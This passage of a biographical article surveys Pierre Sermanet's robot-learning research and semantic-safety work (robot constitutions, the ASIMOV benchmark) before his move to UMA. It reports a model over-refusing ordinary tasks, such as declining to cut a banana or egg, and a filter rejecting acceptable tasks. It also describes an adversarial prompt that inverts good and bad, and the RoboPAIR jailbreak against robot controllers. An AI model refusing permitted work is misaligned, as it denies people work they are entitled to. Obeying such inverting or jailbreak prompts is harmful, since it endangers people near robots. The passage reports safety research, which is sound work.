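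### Adding language

Image goals are awkward because the user needs a picture of the finished job before the robot starts. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Lynch and Sermanet let people type instructions instead. They showed annotators 10,000 of the 10 million stretches of play and asked, "How do I go from start to finish?" The answers included "open the drawer" and "drop the object".

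One network turns goal images into embeddings, another does the same for sentences, and both feed a single policy. Each training step uses a batch of image goals and a batch of sentence goals. The policy learns most of its movement skills from the plentiful images, and it learns what the words mean from the 0.1 per cent of the data that is labelled.

The results below are for policies that took simulated camera images as input. The last column gives success on 925 sequences of four tasks in a row.

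| Training data | Goal given as | 18 single tasks | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task demonstrations, 1.5 hours | Text | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Play, 1.5 hours | Text | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| Play, 7 hours | Image | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| Play, 7 hours | Text | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Play, 7 hours, with a pretrained language model | Text | 74.1% | 61.8% |

Training on play worked much better than training on demonstrations, even with equal recording time, and typed instructions worked as well as pictures. The fourth policy in the table scored 88.5 per cent on single tasks when given exact object positions instead of images, so most of its failures with images came from vision.

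The last policy used sentence embeddings from a model pretrained on text in many languages, which place "shut the door" near "close the door" and its translations. Lynch and Sermanet tested it on about 240,000 instructions in 16 languages, although the robot's training sentences were all in English. It succeeded 56.0 per cent of the time. The policy without the pretrained model still succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time on the same instructions, presumably because the scene alone often suggests what to do. The experiment tested new ways to ask for the 18 familiar tasks, not new tasks.

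None of this work used a physical robot. Sermanet, Lynch and others later applied a related method to one in *GoalsEye* (2022), where a table-tennis robot learned from undirected practice to return balls to chosen targets as well as or better than amateur players. Other researchers refined the original method in simulation. *PLATO* (2022) replaced the fixed one- or two-second stretches with ones built around contact with an object, and *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022) improved the method's components one by one.

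### The large team projects

Starting in 2022, Google's robotics researchers turned to large models trained on text and images from the internet. Sermanet co-authored the papers on four of their best-known projects.

SayCan (2022) used a language model to propose the next step of a task and a robot's trained skills to estimate whether that step was possible in the current scene. PaLM-E (2023) fed camera images into a large language model, making it a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. RT-2 (2023) trained such a model to output robot actions. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled robot recordings from many laboratories and trained shared policies on them.

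The author lists are long, and SayCan's is alphabetical, so they do not show how much of this work was his.

### RoboVQA

His role in *RoboVQA* is clearer, since he is the first of its 21 authors. Vision-language models answered general questions well by 2023, but few had been trained on much footage from robots at work. Sermanet, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected 238 hours of video in three office buildings, showing robots, people, and people using a robot-like grasping tool. The tasks came from users' requests, such as clearing up spilled pistachios or fetching a Covid test from a cabinet.

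As with play, workers labeled the recordings afterwards, dividing each one into steps of about 14 seconds and describing each step. Software then turned the sequence into questions and answers. If a recording shows someone picking up a cup and then rinsing it, the software can generate a question about what should happen after the first step, or whether the cup is already clean at that point. This produced 829,502 pairs of video and text. With robots, recording whole sequences was 2.2 times as fast as recording one step at a time, because nobody had to reset the scene between steps.

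Filming people is faster still, and the team tested whether these videos could replace robot recordings. With 500,000 examples, an even mix of human and robot data gave an error rate of 62.4 per cent on questions about robots, against 62.7 per cent for robot data alone. When the team assumed that robot data cost four times as much, the mix had a slightly higher error rate on questions about robots (65.3 against 63.5 per cent) but a much lower one on questions about people. Human video is therefore a reasonable substitute, though adding it did not clearly improve the model's understanding of robots.

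The team trained a video model with 383 million parameters on these data and measured its planning by intervention rate, the share of steps at which a person has to intervene. The model proposes each step in words, and an operator approves or corrects it. If the operator corrects one proposal in eight, the cognitive intervention rate is 12.5 per cent. The overall rate is the average of this and a physical rate, which measures help with the movement itself. If a person also steers the robot throughout, the physical rate is 100 per cent and the overall rate is 56.25 per cent. Because the operator corrects each mistake, the robot always finishes the task, and the corrections can serve as new training data.

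| Test | RoboVQA model, cognitive rate | PaLM-E, cognitive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded tasks, 854 steps | 44.0% | 81.4% |
| 10 live tasks, person steering the robot | 47.7% | 78.2% |
| 1 easy live task, robot fully autonomous | 40.0% | not tested |

The PaLM-E in these tests had 12 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the RoboVQA model. But it was not trained on the RoboVQA data, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like-for-like. The result is better evidence for the value of the data than for the design of the model. Even the better model needed correction on nearly half its steps, and the fully autonomous test had only five steps.

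Researchers have kept using the dataset. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) includes it as a benchmark but scores answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which is a weaker measure of whether a robot would complete the task.

Google's robots have since moved well beyond these results. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced models that control a humanoid from feet to fingertips. One model plans, and another turns images and instructions into movement. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

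## Robot safety research and the move to UMA

Sermanet's last research subject at Google was how to keep robots from doing harmful things. Most earlier work on robot safety dealt with collisions. But a robot run by a vision-language model can attempt almost any request, and some requests are dangerous even if the arm never bumps into anything, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. Nobody can list all such cases in advance. Researchers call avoiding them semantic safety, which depends on a common-sense understanding of what objects and situations mean.

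### AutoRT's handwritten rules

Google DeepMind encountered the problem when it let language models choose tasks for a fleet of office robots. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) report that 53 robots made 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings over seven months, with more than 20 robots sometimes running at once. The aim was to collect varied training data with few people, so one person supervised three to five mobile robots. Sermanet worked on generating and filtering the tasks and on training and evaluating models.

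Each robot drove to a spot with objects in reach. A vision-language model described the scene, and a language model proposed tasks. In a second pass, a language model rejected unsuitable tasks and assigned the rest to a human operator or to one of two automatic controllers.

The prompts for both passes contained a robot constitution, a set of plain-language rules for the robot's behaviour. The idea came from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers against written principles. The AutoRT team wrote its rules by hand. Some rules adapted Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Others required the robot to stay away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. A third group covered the limits of the robot's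 body, such as having only one arm.

To test the rules, the team set up five scenes with lifelike toy animals, sharp objects or people. With no constitution and no filter, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. When both passes used the constitution, 25 of the 30 tasks left after filtering were safe and feasible. The filter had removed ten unsuitable tasks, but also ten acceptable ones.

The filter did less well in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 deserved rejection. The filter caught 17 of them, and human operators rejected the other 14. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow its instructions, and that such a fleet still needs some human supervision.

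### From a photograph to a constitution

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate descriptions of dangerous situations and write rules against them, because a handwritten list covers only the dangers its writers think of. Sermanet led the work with Anirudha Majumdar, Alex Irpan, Dmitry Kalashnikov and Vikas Sindhwani.

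In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, receives an ordinary image of a tabletop, a frame from the RoboVQA videos, with a request for an edit that would make the scene dangerous. It suggests adding a chainsaw, and Imagen 3, an image generator, adds one to the picture.

Gemini next looks at the altered picture and writes several contexts, each with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but it is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table. An instruction to grab the chainsaw and swing it around is undesirable. In the same step, Gemini writes rules that would prevent the bad actions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

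Repeating this over thousands of scenes produces far more rules than is practical for a prompt. The simplest way to shorten the list is to pick rules at random. Another is to have a language model group and summarise them, which turned 765 rules into a constitution of 306 lines. The method that worked best, Auto-Merge, goes through the rules one at a time and adds each to the constitution only if it covers a new point and creates no ethical conflict.

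An engineer uses the constitution by pasting it into the prompt before the image, context and instruction, then asking whether the instruction violates it. In one test, a robot chef was instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini identified this as a violation, cited the rule about fire and electricity, and proposed turning off the stove first.

### Automatic amendment

Rules written for one scene fail in others. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Sermanet and his co-authors automated the search for such cases:

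1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule gives the wrong result.
2. It writes an amendment that handles the situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no further counterexample.

For the First Law, the process introduced the idea of minimising harm, which would let the robot operate. After about ten rounds, rules tend to become general and wordy, and many resemble one another. The invented situations can also serve as test questions about ethical dilemmas.

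### Results on the ASIMOV benchmark

The team scored the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions it released. Some questions come from the altered photographs, and others from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals, which Gemini rewrote as first-person scenes. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the model must judge the instruction to forget the guard. A third group consists of dilemmas. The validation sets contain 2,273 actions and 1,140 human labels, and the team kept them separate from the material used to produce the rules.

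The alignment rate is the share of questions on which a model's judgement of an action matches the reference label. The team measured it in a normal mode, where Gemini simply answers, and in an adversary mode, where the prompt tells Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution. Adversary mode simulates a robot whose main model has been corrupted, so any remaining good judgement has to come from the written rules.

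| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, 5 rounds of amendment | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds of amendment | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

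The top alignment rate, 84.3 per cent, is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the best constitution on that measure scored only about four points higher than no constitution. Even "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3 per cent in that mode, presumably because Gemini could already recognise harm fairly well. Most of the gain came in adversary mode, and part of it comes from the wording of the test. Gemini had to judge whether an action broke the rules when it had a constitution, but whether the action was undesirable when it had none, and the hostile prompt directly reverses that second judgement.

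Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Before amendment, those rules did worse in normal mode than no rules. But Asimov's laws did worse after amendment, so the results need checking each time.

### Can a model set its own exam?

Gemini wrote most of the questions and rules, and then answered the questions, so a high score might partly measure how consistent Gemini is with itself. To address this, the team had people vote on the desirability of actions and used their votes to decide the reference labels. The team also collected 59 images by hand, with 159 instructions whose desirability depends on the picture, such as "Place finger under this".

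These measures help, but they have limits. Voters can correct Gemini's label for a situation but cannot add situations that Gemini did not generate. There are only about half as many human labels as actions in the validation sets. The handmade set accounts for 7 per cent of those actions, and the paper reports no human labels for it, so its answers presumably come from the people who made it.

The results on the hospital questions answer the objection better, because the generated rules all came from photographs, not injury reports. With a short generated constitution, Gemini's alignment rate on these questions rose from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6 to 93.2 per cent. The rules therefore carry over to new material and to another company's model. The effect is still small. This set has 163 human labels, so five percentage points come to about eight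 answers. Another limitation is that Gemini itself turned the hospital reports into questions.

### No universal constitution

Sermanet and his co-authors write that they "do not advocate for a specific universal constitution", because rules have to suit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. Robots in a factory may have to freeze whenever a person comes near, while robots in a hospital need to work next to people. They defend the format because people can read a written rule, argue about it and change it. People should review every generated constitution before using it, and the authors offer their own examples for research only.

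Some generated rules show why review matters. One required the robot to avoid door handles unless an adult was supervising, which would make most robots useless but might suit some healthcare settings. In live tests over a video call, Gemini correctly approved cutting a banana with a knife and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion, it refused to cut the banana because it classified it as fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. The paper does not call that an error, since people disagree about it.

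The top-scoring constitution fits poorly with the case for readable rules. It has almost 300,000 characters, which Sermanet and his co-authors concede is very long for a person to read and slow for a robot to process. Another constitution, with 32 rules drawn from science fiction, seems a better compromise between score and length, since it reached 82.3 per cent with only 12,545 characters.

Sermanet and his co-authors do not think a constitution is enough by itself, so they propose a "safety brain", a protected second model that checks each command before it reaches the motors. They did not build the full system, but they tested the checking step on seven driving situations from RoboPAIR, an attack that tricks robot-controlling models into giving dangerous commands. The checker caught every bad command with some constitutions. It also caught every one without a constitution, provided the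 prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a warning that the situation was real. In this small test, the second check mattered at least as much as the constitution.

### Rules from science fiction

Science fiction was another source of rules. *SciFi-Benchmark*, a companion paper from the same year by Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, uses a language model to recall scenarios from science fiction and turn them into multiple-choice questions. The training part of ASIMOV includes 9,056 of these situations, with 53,384 possible actions. On the ASIMOV benchmark, a constitution of 128 rules drawn from fiction averaged 81.7 per cent before any amendment, against 74.5 per cent for 128 rules drawn from photographs. The fiction rules did slightly worse in normal mode, at 83.9 against 85.6 per cent, but much better in adversary mode, at 79.6 against 63.4 per cent. This is perhaps because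 stories about robots often involve harmful orders, and one of the resulting rules forbids following them. After ten rounds of amendment the averages were nearly equal, at 83.6 per cent for the fiction rules and 84.3 per cent for the photograph rules.

### ASIMOV-2.0

Abhishek Jindal led the next version of the benchmark, in September 2025, with Sermanet among the co-authors. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos of accidents and 164 images paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as the heaviest load it can lift. Five people labeled each injury scenario and video, and the team discarded cases on which the labelers disagreed too much, which made the reference answers more reliable than in the first version.

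The leading models of the time showed three weaknesses:

- **Video.** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. On videos, the accuracy gap was 40 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, and much smaller for Gemini.
- **The robot's own body.** Asked to point at objects that a robot could safely handle, models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.
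- **Speed.** Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, and these are the ones most likely to fit on a robot.

The models also made errors in timing. When asked for the last moment at which someone could have prevented the accident, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of the videos. In the other 44 per cent, a robot relying on its answer would act too early or too late. More reasoning time reduced errors for all the models, and Jindal and colleagues reduced them further by training models to reason about a robot's limits before answering.

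Google's next benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, followed in July 2026, after Sermanet had left.

### UMA

Sermanet probably left Google DeepMind between March and October 2025, though no source gives the date. He was still listed under Google DeepMind in March 2025, but the project page of Jindal and colleagues lists an affiliation for every author except him. Rémi Cadène, UMA's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the founders had created the company nine months earlier.

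UMA, short for Universal Mechanical Assistant, announced itself on 1 December 2025, with Sermanet as chief science officer. Cadène previously worked on Tesla's Autopilot and its Optimus humanoid, then led LeRobot, an open-source robotics project at Hugging Face. Simon Alibert, the chief technology officer, co-founded LeRobot. Robert Knight, the chief robot officer, has designed humanoid robots for more than 25 years.

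LeCun, Sermanet's doctoral adviser, sits on UMA's advisory board, according to Cavaglioni's *UMA is pushing Europe towards the next era of autonomous machines* (2025). UMA also names LeCun as a backer, along with Soumith Chintala, Sermanet's co-author on the house-number research. Some reports, including The Next Web's *Ex-Tesla Optimus scientist launches UMA to build Europe’s humanoid robot*, still place LeCun at Meta, which he had left by then.

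The company has not disclosed how much it raised. The Next Web reported that it was seeking about $40 million. In August 2026, Le Recul's *Le robot humanoïde français tient debout. C'est la partie facile* treated that sum as raised, but Cadène had declined in July to confirm any figure.

That month UMA presented Northstar, the design for a light, human-sized robot with a blank visor and a removable fabric suit containing sensors. A person remotely operates the working prototype, Version Zero, according to French Tech Journal's *UMA Shows Its Hand*. By August the company had named the prototype Astro, and a neural network could keep it upright when someone pushed it, though it stayed attached to a safety cable during demonstrations. Le Recul says it is 1.60 metres tall and weighs 50 kilograms, but those figures come from a television report, not from UMA. The first product will have wheels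 instead of legs, and UMA planned a concept prototype of it for the end of 2026.

UMA calls its training method Real-Time Learning. The robot starts from demonstrations of a task, then practises it under an operator's supervision, guided by defined goals and rewards. In UMA's videos, robot arms sort cables, shampoo bottles and fragile boxes while staff block them and move things around. Cadène told French Tech Journal that the system runs reliably for hours, but he would not explain the method in detail. The company has given no success rates that would let outsiders compare it with other robots.
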